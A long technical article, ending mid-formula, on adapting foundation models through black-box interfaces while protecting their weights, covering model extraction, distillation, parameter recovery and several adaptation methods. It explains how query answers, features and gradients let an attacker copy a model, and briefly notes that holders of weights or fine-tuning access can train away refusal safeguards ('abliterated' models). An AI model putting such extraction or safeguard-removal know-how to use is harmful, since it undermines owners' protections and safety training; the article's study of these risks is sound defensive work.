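# Black-box adaptation of foundation models and the protection of proprietary weights

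## Weights, features and the ways a model can be copied

Black-box adaptation means fitting a trained model to a new task without being able to see the numbers inside it. It matters chiefly for foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and that many people then fit to their own tasks, such as reading X-rays or sorting customer letters. The developer may want to sell or share this use without giving away the model. One arrangement meant to allow this is to run the model on the developer's servers and return an intermediate result for each input, which users can then use to train a small model of their own. How well this protects the large model is a question of computer security as much as of machine learning, because every result the server returns also provides information about the model.

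### From an image to a label

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. A training program sets them by feeding the network examples, scoring the errors with a loss function, and calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The list of these rates of change, one for each weight, is the gradient. The program then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Designers choose the architecture, meaning the number, size and order of the layers, and its description may fit on a page. The architecture and the weights together make up the model.

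*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the design of ResNet-50, an image classifier that researchers still use as a standard test object. The *resnet50* page in the manual for PyTorch, a popular software library, lists 25,557,032 weights in a file of 97.8 megabytes. The library offers two versions of that file for the same architecture. One picks the right category out of 1,000 for 76.1% of test photographs and the other for 80.9%, because the second comes from a newer training recipe. Anyone can read the architecture in the paper, but what a developer gains by training is stored in the weights file, which takes seconds to copy.

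Before a photograph enters this network, software crops it to 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the picture and produces a grid of 112 × 112 cells with 64 numbers in each. Later layers shrink the grid and put more numbers in each cell, ending with a grid of 7 × 7 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. The network then averages each of the 2,048 numbers over the 49 cells. This loses most of the information about where in the picture a pattern appeared, and a pattern that registers in a single cell has a weight of 1/49 in the average.

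The 2,048 numbers that remain are the features, or embedding, of the photograph, and the part of the network that computed them is the encoder. A single feature seldom has a meaning we could put into words, but the whole list is useful because pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists.

The head turns features into an answer. In ResNet-50 it is one layer that computes z = Wh + b, where h is the feature vector, W is a table of 1,000 × 2,048 weights and b is a list of 1,000 offsets. The result z holds one raw score, or logit, for each category. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the label is the category with the highest probability. For example, if there are three categories with logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and under 1%. Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the pᵢ, which are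 the logits minus a constant that is the same for every category. The head has 2,049,000 weights, about 8% of the model, and the encoder has the rest.

A user with a different task can keep the encoder and replace the head. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) describes doing this with a ResNet-50, one of its comparison models. The researchers replaced the final layer with one that passes its input through unchanged, collected the 2,048 features of each X-ray, and fitted a logistic regression, the simplest kind of head, to predict a yes-or-no label. The encoder was "frozen", meaning its weights stayed fixed. This head has 2,049 weights, compared with about 23.5 million in the encoder.

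### Why owners keep the weights back

The most obvious reason to protect a model's weights is financial. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports a hardware cost of $61,000 for one training run of a Google model with 340 million weights, and adds that the search for a good architecture and good training settings often costs more than the final run. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure above $1 million for a large version of BERT, a language encoder. Both figures date from when models were much smaller. An owner who charges per query recovers the training cost slowly, and a customer who can get a copy of the model has no reason to keep paying.

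A developer who keeps the weights private can also update, restrict or withdraw the model after release, and can see who uses it for what. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* contrasts this with an open-weight model, a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and share, and that nobody can recall. The difference affects safeguards most, because a model learns to refuse requests such as help with a bomb through training, and anyone who holds the weights can train or edit that refusal away. The same commentary reports almost no guardrails on "abliterated" open-weight models, which have been modified to remove the tendency to refuse.

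Access to a model's weights also makes other attacks easier. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model err, and an attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient to find the most damaging change. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, observed that many attacks on the privacy of training data work better when the attacker can inspect the model, and that someone who has learned how a spam filter decides can often evade it. A good copy of the model is enough for many of these purposes. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, write that a successful copy makes it possible to recover training data and construct adversarial inputs, among other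 things.

### Taking the file, solving for the weights, training a copy

People use "stealing a model" to mean three acts that have little in common technically, and a measure that stops one may do nothing to prevent the others.

An intruder or a dishonest employee can copy the weight files from the machine that stores them. The thief then has an exact copy of the model and never uses the query interface, so the interface's design offers no protection. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, somebody misused internal credentials. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company later found this breach had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the incomplete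 models as incomplete model weights, and notes that the company's first statement had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. In the second break-in, the intruder reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Owners need access controls and monitoring on every machine that holds the weight files, including machines that belong to somebody else.

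In parameter recovery, an attacker with only query access sends inputs, records the answers and treats the weights as unknowns in a set of equations. Tramèr and colleagues showed that for the simplest models this takes only simple algebra. A logistic regression on d inputs returns the probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β))), where x is the input and w and β are the weights. This rearranges to log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The answer gives the left side, so each query yields one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries, or eleven for a model with ten inputs, are almost always enough to solve for the weights.

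Deep networks are much harder to copy, and "exact" needs a careful definition for them because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, many networks with different weights compute the same function. Their example uses ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling every weight and offset that feeds such a unit, and halving every weight that leads out of it, changes none of the network's answers. Neither does reordering the units within a layer. An attacker who sees only the answers can therefore narrow the search to a family of equivalent networks, but cannot tell which one is the original. The best such an attacker can get is a functionally equivalent model, whose output matches the original's on every possible input. For most purposes, that model is as useful as the original weights.

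An attacker can make a functional copy without access to the weights, by collecting the original's answers to a large set of inputs and training a new network on them, perhaps with a different architecture. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it is a routine and legitimate technique when a developer uses it to make a small model from its own large one. The copy performs about as well as the original, but its weights are different, so comparing the two files would not show where it came from. Such copying is now a dispute between states as well as companies. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based firms of industrial-scale distillation of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

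### Accuracy and fidelity

"Model extraction" is the common name for both ways of copying through queries. Tramèr and colleagues began the study of it in commercial services in 2016. Learning theorists had long asked how many queries it takes to identify an unknown function, and Lowd and Meek had already devised an algorithm for extracting linear classifiers that return only a label. By then, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML had begun offering predictions over the internet, and all four returned precise confidence values along with the label.

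Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then attacked those models as an outsider would. With between 650 and 4,013 queries, they made copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At BigML's basic rates, the longest of these attacks would have cost between 40 cents and $20. The targets were logistic regressions and decision trees, far smaller than any foundation model, so these prices don't indicate what a large encoder would cost to copy. A more lasting finding is that the number of queries needed depended largely on how much detail each answer gave. When the attacker saw labels without confidence values, some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many queries to extract.

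Jagielski and colleagues later sorted the attacks by what the attacker wants. If O(x) is the original's label for input x, C(x) is the copy's label and y is the true one, then accuracy is the probability that C(x) = y. Fidelity, or agreement, is the probability that C(x) = O(x), whether or not the original is right. The two goals differ when the original makes mistakes. If the original labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a copy that repeats all 1,000 answers has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A copy that labels 950 correctly is more accurate, but it must differ from the original on at least 50 images, so its fidelity is at most 95%.

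The right measure of a copy depends on the attacker's motive. A thief who wants a free product cares about accuracy and would prefer a copy without the original's errors. An attacker who wants to prepare adversarial examples on the copy and then use them on the original needs the copy to reproduce those errors too, because adversarial examples transfer more often between models that fail on the same inputs.

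A fidelity figure also means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement between copy and original on both ordinary test data and points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. A copy can do well on the test data but badly on the uniform points. Functional equivalence means 100% fidelity on every possible input.

Neither definition applies directly to an encoder, because an encoder returns no label that could be right or wrong. Dziedzic and colleagues instead fit a new linear head to the copied encoder for each of several tasks and compare the resulting accuracies with the original encoder's. This is a sensible test of whether the thief has obtained something useful, but it does not show whether the copy would make the same mistakes as the original.

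### What a feature interface withholds and what it gives away

Tramèr and colleagues call a model white-box if users may download it and run it themselves, and black-box if they can reach it only through queries. Gray-box access falls between the two, with the owner releasing some internal signal, such as gradients, but keeping the weights. Feature-only adaptation is black-box because the user sends inputs, receives features and trains only on those features.

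*Black Box Few-Shot Adaptation for Vision-Language models* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to adapt a model that places images and texts in a shared feature space, using features computed in advance and without access to the model's weights. The favoured method had been to learn a "soft prompt", a string of trainable vectors that goes into the text encoder together with the name of each category. Improving the prompt requires knowing how a change to the encoder's input would alter its output, and computing that gradient means working backwards through the encoder's weights.

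A user can train a head without access to the encoder because the head comes after it. For a softmax head with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the table W is (p − y)hᵀ, where p is now the list of predicted probabilities, y is a list with a one for the true category and zeros elsewhere, and h is the encoder's output. The user already has p, y and h, so no gradient has to pass back through the encoder, and the owner can return h while keeping the encoder private.

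A feature interface withholds the model's parameters and internal gradients, so users cannot simply download the model. This claim is narrow, because it leaves open whether a user can build something just as good from what the interface returns.

A model that returns features may be easier to copy than one that returns only labels. A label out of 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits of information, while a vector of 2,048 features, stored at the usual 32 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Much of this is redundant, since features overlap and their last digits hardly matter, but the vector still carries far more information than the label. The features can also serve directly as training targets. To train a copy g of an encoder f, one can feed both the same images and adjust g until the squared distance between g(x) and f(x) is small for each image x. Every query then supplies 2,048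 target values instead of the single label a classifier would return, and the images need no labels.

Dziedzic and colleagues therefore suspected that encoders would be more vulnerable to extraction than classifiers, and in experiments they made usable copies of several encoders. Features are worth paying for because they carry enough information about the input for a simple head to succeed on tasks the owner never planned for, and this also makes them good training targets for a copy. Owners can shorten the vectors or add noise to them, but Dziedzic and colleagues warn that this also lowers the quality of the features legitimate users receive.

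## Ways to let others adapt a model without giving them its weights

Returning features is one of several ways to let a customer adapt a model to a task while the owner keeps all or most of the weights. These methods differ in what leaves the owner's servers and in who sees the customer's data. The second difference can decide the choice for a hospital that is not allowed to send its records to anyone. The table lists the methods roughly from most to least revealing. Encrypted adaptation is last because what it reveals depends on which results the customer can decrypt.

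| Arrangement | What the user sends | What the user receives | Who sees the task data | What the owner still risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the user's device, partly locked | Nothing | Damaged weights, plus a key inside protected hardware | The user | Loss of the key; repair of the damaged weights by further training |
| Compressed stand-in with trainable outer layers | The trained outer layers | Some real layers and a weaker version of the rest | The user in training, the owner in later use | The stand-in may be good enough to keep |
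| Gradients | Inputs, and how the loss depends on the output | Outputs and gradients for the input | The owner sees inputs | Each answer tells more about the weights than an output does |
| Features | Inputs | Feature vectors | The owner sees inputs, the user keeps labels | A functional copy of the encoder |
| Output scores | Inputs, often many altered versions | A score for each category | The owner sees inputs | A copy for one task; leaks about the last layer |
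| Text only | Questions | Written answers | The owner sees questions | Distillation from the text |
| Fine-tuning by the owner | Labelled examples, then questions | Answers from a customised model | The owner sees everything | Distillation; training that removes safeguards |
| Encrypted adaptation | Encrypted inputs | Results that only the user can decrypt | The user | Copying from the decrypted results, with queries the owner cannot inspect |

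### Weights on the user's machine

A phone maker may want an encoder to run on the phone, so that it works offline and photographs never leave the device. Having the app output only features would do little to protect the weights, because the phone has to load them to run the encoder, and whoever holds the phone can inspect its memory. Encrypting the weights does not help once the program decrypts them to run.

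*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes locking away a small but essential part of the weights. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a table of weights W into a sum of very simple tables, ordered from largest to smallest. The owner subtracts the largest few (four in most of the tests) from a layer's table, puts the damaged remainder on the device, and adds the missing part to a LoRA adapter. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a common form of fine-tuning that leaves W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin tables. The owner splits this adapter in two, leaving one piece in ordinary storage and keeping the other as a key in a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that other software on the device cannot read. With the key, the pieces add up to exactly W + BA, the fine-tuned weights.

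Without the key, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced pictures with no coherent structure. Their CLIP score, which uses an OpenAI model to measure how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. With the key, the outputs matched the original's, and one block of the network ran 0.22% slower on a smartphone. An attacker can try to repair the model by training it further. One pass over 100,000 samples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Ahn and colleagues consider this far below the original, but a thief might find it good enough. They claim practical resistance rather than a cryptographic guarantee, and they do not consider physical attacks or leaked keys.

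Publishing several fine-tuned versions of a model can reveal the base weights, even if the owner withholds them. Each version is the same base weights W plus a different small correction, and an attack called Spectral DeTuning uses several versions to solve for W.

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) also puts weights on the customer's machine, but from a deliberately worse model. The method works with transformers, the layered architecture behind most current language and image models. For a language model, the customer receives the first two and last two layers unchanged, plus an emulator, which is a compressed stand-in for the layers between. The customer trains the outer layers on private data while the emulator stays fixed, then returns the trained layers to the owner, who combines them with the original middle layers. The training data never leave the customer, although questions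 to the finished model still go to the owner. Combined with LoRA, the method trained GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, 6.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning and with less than a fifth of the memory.

The emulator has to resemble the original closely enough to steer the training, yet perform badly enough that no customer would settle for it. An emulator of the language model OPT-1.3B met both conditions on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The original model answered 23.4% correctly before any tuning, the tuned emulator 24.8%, and the full model with the returned layers 29.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. On image classification, the emulator and the full model performed almost equally well. With a large CLIP encoder and the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, the emulator reached 90.5% and the full model 91.0%, so a customer with that task could use the emulator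 instead of the full model. Xiao and colleagues suspect that such image sets are too easy to reveal differences between large and small models.

The emulator also contains much of the original model, because the basic recipe removes some of the middle layers and keeps the rest unchanged. For OPT-6.7B, the customer therefore received 22 of the 32 layers with their original weights, four outer ones and 18 from the middle. For smaller models, the researchers trained the emulator further to imitate the real middle, which changes its weights but makes it a better free substitute for the full model. For GPT2-XL, this training cut the tuned emulator's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 30.5 to 17.6, while the full model with the returned layers improved only from 19.7 to 14.9. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge they have not ruled out that the full model or the customer's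 data could be reconstructed from the pieces the two sides exchange.

### Gradients without weights

A customer may want to train a component that processes inputs before they reach the encoder, such as a filter that makes sketches look more like photographs. If the whole model stays on the server, only the owner can compute the gradient needed to train that component. The customer can send an image, receive the output, and send back the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The server then backpropagates through the model and returns the gradient with respect to the image. The weights and their gradients stay on the server.

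In *Task-Specific Adaptation with Restricted Model Access*, Levy, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to adapt a model without access to its weights. In the DarkGray-box setting, the customer trains a small filter in front of the model and a linear layer behind it, and receives gradients only at the model's normal input. The LightGray-box setting adds entry points between the hidden layers, where the customer inserts trainable vectors. This reveals more about the model, including the size of the layers at those points.

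How much the gradients add to plain features depends heavily on the task. On ImageNet photographs, with 16 labelled examples per category, they added nothing. A linear layer on the features and the DarkGray-box method, which uses gradients, both classified 66.9% correctly. In finding a picture from its caption in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the right picture came first 51.4% of the time with features alone and 53.2% with gradients. In a search for photographs of a particular make, model and year of car, gradients raised the result from 78.1% to 97.2%, close to the 98.1% from retraining the entire model.

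Hand-drawn sketches were harder, since the encoder had learned from photographs. The system found the exact photograph behind a sketch 21.1% of the time with features alone, 31.2% in the DarkGray-box setting, 53.4% in the LightGray-box setting and 69.2% after full retraining. More entry points usually helped, but the LightGray-box method scored lower than the DarkGray-box method at sorting sketches into the ImageNet categories (60.1% versus 67.5%).

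Gradients also give an attacker more information than scores do. In the logistic regression that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the gradient of log(p / (1 − p)) with respect to the d-dimensional input x is the weight vector w. One answer with a gradient therefore reveals all the weights, while scores alone would take d + 1 queries. Deep networks are harder to recover, and Levy and colleagues argue that recovering an arbitrary network from its input gradients is not yet practical. But they did not test this, and they cite earlier work that reconstructed a two-layer network from gradients, so the security of this interface is still unknown.

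Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrap The Original Latent*, call a similar service back-propagated black-box adaptation. They consider a hospital that has unlabelled scans and wants its own small model for outlining organs. The hospital first trains this model on labels from the owner's model. It then alternates between training an adapter, which alters the scans to suit the owner's model, and training its own model. It trains the adapter with the returned gradients while holding its own model fixed, then holds the adapter fixed and trains its own model on the improved outputs from the owner's model.

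On photographs of the retina, the overlap between predicted and true outlines was 79.9% for the owner's model, 82.7% for the hospital's model without gradients and 85.1% with them. The benefit of using gradients is uncertain, because results for the hospital's model varied by seven or eight points around each average, and on heart scans gradients added only 0.3 points. Either way, the hospital ends up with a private model trained with the help of the owner's outputs.

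### Features and output scores

A feature interface requires no backward pass through the owner's model. The customer sends each image once, stores the returned feature vector, and can train any number of heads without further queries. The owner sees the images but not the labels.

Many services return only a score for each category. Without the model's features, a customer cannot train a new head on them, but can still change the input. A visual prompt is a pattern of small changes to an image's pixels, chosen to improve the model's performance on the customer's task. To train one without gradients, the customer changes the prompt slightly, checks the scores, and keeps the changes that help. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (Oh, Seo and colleagues, 2024) presents a systematic way to do this, called BlackVIP.

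Let φ be the list of numbers that determine the prompt and L(φ) the loss. BlackVIP draws a random direction Δ, which in the simplest version has +1 or −1 in each place, and queries the service twice, once with φ + cΔ and once with φ − cΔ, where c is a small step. The gradient estimate is then

ê = [L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)] / (2c) · Δ.

Suppose φ has two entries, both equal to 1, and the loss is φ₁² + 3φ₂², a formula the customer does not know. The true gradient is (2, 6). With c = 0.1 and Δ = (+1, −1), the two queries give losses of 3.64 and 4.44. Dividing their difference, −0.80, by 0.2 gives −4, so the estimate is (−4, +4). The first entry has the wrong sign, although a small step against this estimate would still lower the loss. With Δ = (+1, +1), the losses are 4.84 and 3.24, and the estimate is (8, 8). The average of the two estimates is (2, 6), the true gradient. The opposite directions,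 (−1, +1) and (−1, −1), give the same two estimates, so the method is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off.

The error in the estimate grows with the number of values being trained, because each value's estimate picks up the effect of all the others. BlackVIP therefore trains a small network with about 9,000 weights that produces a prompt, a set of pixel changes, for each image, whereas an earlier method trained 69,000 pixel values directly. It also carries over part of each previous step to smooth out the noise.

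With 16 labelled images per category and CLIP as the hidden model, this raised average accuracy over 14 datasets from 57.6% to 64.0%. A visual prompt trained with true gradients reached 71.1%. Most of the gain came from tasks that CLIP did badly. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 18.1% to 44.3%, but accuracy on food dishes rose only from 86.1% to 86.6%. Oh and colleagues estimated that 10,000 queries would cost $12 at the rates of Clarifai, a commercial image service. They also found that training with true gradients would need 50 times fewer iterations for the same result.

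The approach seems to work less well on newer models. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4o with EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten categories. They spent $101, and accuracy rose from 59.4% to 60.1%. An example in the paper's supplement suggests why. When a visual prompt was added to a picture of a flower, GPT-4o's response mentioned the added noise and named the same flower as before. GPT-4o also gave no probabilities by default, so the researchers had to ask it to write a confidence for each category, and these written numbers may not reflect a tiny change.

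Scores are less informative than features, but precise ones can still reveal something about a model's last layer.

### Text answers and fine-tuning by the owner

When a language model returns only text, a customer can ask for several answers and choose among them. *BBOX-ADAPTER* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model, with 100 to 300 million weights, to make this choice on the customer's side. The large model proposes several first sentences, and the small one scores them and keeps the best three. The large model then continues each of these, and the process repeats until the answers are complete. If p(y|x) is the large model's probability of answer y to question x, and g(x, y) is the small model's score, the combined system is meant to produce y with probability proportional to p(y|x) · exp(g(x, y)). Neither side needs to know p, because the large model already samples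 its answers according to p.

The small model learns to score correct answers higher than answers the combined system has produced, and training repeats with fresh answers from the system. Where no correct answers are available, a stronger model can pick the best candidate instead. The method can only choose among text the large model might have written without it, and it needs many samples for every question.

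Sun and colleagues tested their adaptation method on GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with fine-tuning by the provider, which Microsoft's Azure service offered. In provider fine-tuning, the customer uploads labelled examples, the provider trains the model, and the customer queries the result through the usual interface. The provider can use gradients and change weights, while the customer controls a few settings and may never learn which layers the training changed.

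Neither the provider's fine-tuning nor the small ranking model was better on every task. On school mathematics problems, the plain model got 67.5% right, the fine-tuned version 69.9%, and the best version of the ranking model 74.3%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the plain model got 66.6%, fine-tuning 76.9%, and ranking 72.3%. On questions that invite common misconceptions, fine-tuning beat ranking by more than eleven points.

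Training for StrategyQA cost $153 through the provider and $3.48 with the ranking model. Answering a thousand questions then cost $7.50 through the provider and $5.37 with the ranking model, compared with $0.41 for the plain model, so the ranking model's samples would soon become a noticeable expense for a customer with many questions. The ranking method is probably still cheap to train and expensive to run, although GPT-3.5 Turbo and these prices are long out of date.

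Sun and colleagues present their method as the more private one. The labelled answers do stay with the customer, but the questions still go to the provider, which may not be private enough for hospital records.

Fine-tuning as a service gives customers only the model's text output. Its particular danger is that customers could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the owner has to check both the examples they upload and the resulting model.

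### Adaptation on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers that it cannot read. The customer encrypts the data, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and the customer decrypts the result. In principle, this keeps the data from the model's owner and the weights from the customer. But networks also use operations that are neither additions nor multiplications, such as the cut-off in a ReLU unit, so designers have to replace them with polynomial approximations. Multiplying encrypted numbers is also far slower than multiplying ordinary ones.

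*I can't see it but I can Fine-tune it* (2024) describes BlindTuner, which fine-tunes image transformers in this way and matches the accuracy of training without encryption. The paper leaves larger models and harder image sets to future work. BlindFed, which Tastan and Nandakumar presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, lets several data owners adapt one foundation model together without showing their data to each other or to the model's owner. It trains small adapters and sends no gradients back through the foundation model. It is still much slower than the same training without encryption, because it needs heavy communication between the parties and a lot of computation on the model owner's servers.

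Encryption protects the customer's data better than it protects the model. Once decrypted, a result is as useful for copying the model as one sent unencrypted, and the model's owner can no longer check the queries for signs of copying. BlindFed tries to make up for this by shuffling the samples and choosing parts of the network at random, to make it hard for a data owner to match inputs to outputs.

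### Querying for a while, then training a local model

The interfaces above require the customer to keep using the service. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called AReS that needs the service only at the start. The customer sends each training image to the service once and stores the returned probabilities. On their own machine, they freeze a public encoder and train a linear layer on top to reproduce those probabilities. They then train a visual prompt on this local model, using true gradients and the correct labels.

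For the EuroSAT test, this took 160 queries to GPT-4o and cost about 30 cents. The local model classified 87.2% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 59.4% for GPT-4o without adaptation. Labeling the 8,100 test photographs with GPT-4o would have cost another $14.60, income that GPT-4o's owner loses each time the local model labels a batch of that size instead.

When CLIP was the service, most of AReS's improvement on satellite images came from the public encoder and the labelled images. AReS reached 85.7%, compared with 47.9% for CLIP itself, but training the same encoder on the same labelled images without any service reached 80.1%. The service's answers therefore added 5.6 points. Given this, the GPT-4o result does not show that 160 queries extracted GPT-4o's knowledge of satellite images. The local model also performed poorly where the public encoder was weak. It recognised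 68.8% of dishes and 43.2% of cars, while CLIP itself recognised 85.9% and 65.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem that the local model's expected loss exceeds the service's by at most ε. The proof uses the fact that cross-entropy loss cannot change by more than the summed differences between two sets of logits. But it assumes that those differences average at most ε even after each model has received its own best prompt. Because the initial training on the service's answers does not guarantee this, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

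Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, still use the large model but call it less often during training. They build on proxy tuning, in which a customer fine-tunes a small open model and adds the change in its logits to the large model's logits. An improved version also uses the large model's logits during training, which requires a query for every training example. Xie and colleagues query only a varied selection of around 1% to 2% of the examples and fit a Gaussian process to the answers. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts values between known points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Its predictions replace the large model's answers during training, and the program queries the large model only when the uncertainty is high.

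With Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion weights as the small and large model, the method averaged 92.1% accuracy on eleven language tasks, compared with 91.8% for the version that queried every example. But fine-tuning the small model alone gave 90.8%, so the large model contributed little. In a test with Llama 2 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, the method still worked well after only two queries for 8,551 examples, which also suggests that the large model contributed little. The adapted system still needs the large model's logits for every new question, so it is not an independent copy.

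All of this is at least partly distillation. Zhang and colleagues concede that their first step works like distillation but argue that its purpose is different, since it only prepares the local model for further training. The owner cannot see that purpose, because a log of 160 satellite photographs looks the same whether the customer is testing the service, adapting it or preparing to leave it. A limit low enough to stop 160 queries would also stop ordinary customers. Whether this counts as adaptation or extraction depends on what the owner has allowed, so the terms of service need to state whether customers may train their own models on the answers.

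## Adapting a model from its features alone

A customer who receives only features can often train a good classifier in minutes on an ordinary computer. But this does not change the encoder, so if the features lack information the task depends on, the customer's training cannot recover it.

### From task data to a working head

The customer first divides the labelled data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for one final check. Related items have to go into the same set. Two X-rays of one patient look alike, so a head trained on the first will score too well on the second. Satellite pictures of neighbouring places cause the same problem. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) divided the globe into blocks 200 km square and put each block entirely into one set.

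The customer then sends every item to the service once and stores each returned vector with its label and the encoder version. For 100,000 images and 2,048 features at four bytes each, the vectors take up about 820 megabytes. *CanViT* (2026) describes training heads on such stored vectors for five versions of DINOv3, a family of image encoders from Meta.

Next, the customer trains several heads, compares them on the validation set and checks the best one on the test set. Once that head is in use, each new input still goes to the owner's server, which returns its features. The head runs on the customer's machine and turns those features into an answer.

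New inputs need the same preparation as the training data. Google's *Embeddings* guide for its Gemini feature service recommends adding a short instruction such as "task: classification" to each text and stresses using it consistently. The service returns a vector of 3,072 numbers by default but can return a shorter one. On a standard set of tests for text features, an earlier version of the encoder scored 68.2 with 2,048 numbers, 68.0 with 768 and 63.3 with 128, so shortening the vector to 768 numbers can save a good deal of storage with little loss of accuracy.

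### Nearest neighbours and linear heads

The simplest head needs no training at all. To classify a new input with features h, it compares h with every stored vector hᵢ by cosine similarity,

s(h, hᵢ) = h·hᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖hᵢ‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then takes the k most similar stored items and returns their most common label. If k is 5 and three of the five nearest X-rays show pneumonia, the answer is pneumonia. The weakness of this method is that it cannot learn which features matter. If many of them reflect the make of the scanner, the nearest X-rays may simply come from the same machine.

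A linear head, like the last layer of ResNet-50, can learn to ignore such features. It computes z = Wh + b, and training looks for the W and b that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ −log pᵢ(yᵢ) + λ‖W‖²,

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability the head gives to the correct label of training item i. The second term discourages large weights, and the customer chooses λ on the validation set. Researchers call this a linear probe when they use it to judge an encoder. The loss has no false minima, so a standard program will find the best linear head if it runs long enough.

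Ouali and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour and linear heads on 11 image datasets, with 16 labelled images per category. On features from MoCo v3, an encoder trained on unlabelled photographs, nearest-neighbour heads averaged 54.6% accuracy and linear heads 60.0%.

### Linear Feature Alignment

With so few labelled images, the category names are a useful extra source of information. CLIP's image and text encoders share a feature space, so CLIP can classify an image without labelled examples by choosing the category whose name has the vector most similar to the image's. But the image and text vectors do not line up exactly, and the mismatch tends to be worse in specialised subjects. Ouali and colleagues propose Linear Feature Alignment (LFA), which uses the labelled images to correct this mismatch.

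Let X be a table with one row of d features for each of N training images, and Y a table with one row for each category name. P is a table of zeros and ones that assigns each image to its category, so PY lists the correct name vector for every image. LFA looks for a d × d table W that moves the image vectors onto the name vectors:

minimise ‖XW − PY‖²,

where the double bars mean the sum of squares over all entries. An unrestricted W could stretch and squash the features in any way that suited the training images. Ouali and colleagues first restrict it to orthogonal tables, those with WᵀW = I, which can rotate or reflect the vectors but leave all lengths and angles unchanged. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution.

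Because W does not change lengths, only one term of the expanded square depends on it, and the whole is smallest when the trace of WᵀXᵀPY, the sum of its diagonal entries, is largest. The singular value decomposition of XᵀPY is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers σᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then equals Σᵢ σᵢqᵢᵢ, where Q = VᵀWᵀU. Q is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Q is the identity matrix I. This gives W_op = UVᵀ. The calculation took four seconds for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

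The rotation overfits badly. On ImageNet, it reduced CLIP's accuracy from 62.8% to 52.5%. Ouali and colleagues therefore pull it back towards the identity, which leaves every vector where it was:

W = (1 − β)W_op + βI.

Suppose there are only two features, and the best rotation turns every image vector by 90 degrees. Then W_op has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and it moves an image at (1, 0) to (0, 1). With β = 0.8, W has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.8), and the same image moves to (0.8, 0.2). It turns by only 14 degrees, and its length shrinks from 1 to about 0.82. If the image vectors were 90 degrees out of alignment with the text vectors, pulling W toward the identity matrix would undo most of the correction. The pull makes sense for CLIP because its image and text vectors already roughly agree. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy to 64.8%.

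Many images were still closer to a wrong name than to the right one. A few name vectors acted as hubs, meaning they were the nearest name for large numbers of unrelated images. The last step of LFA adjusts W by gradient descent to reduce this. For image i, the loss is

(1/k) Σⱼ max(dᵢᵢ − dᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ, 0),

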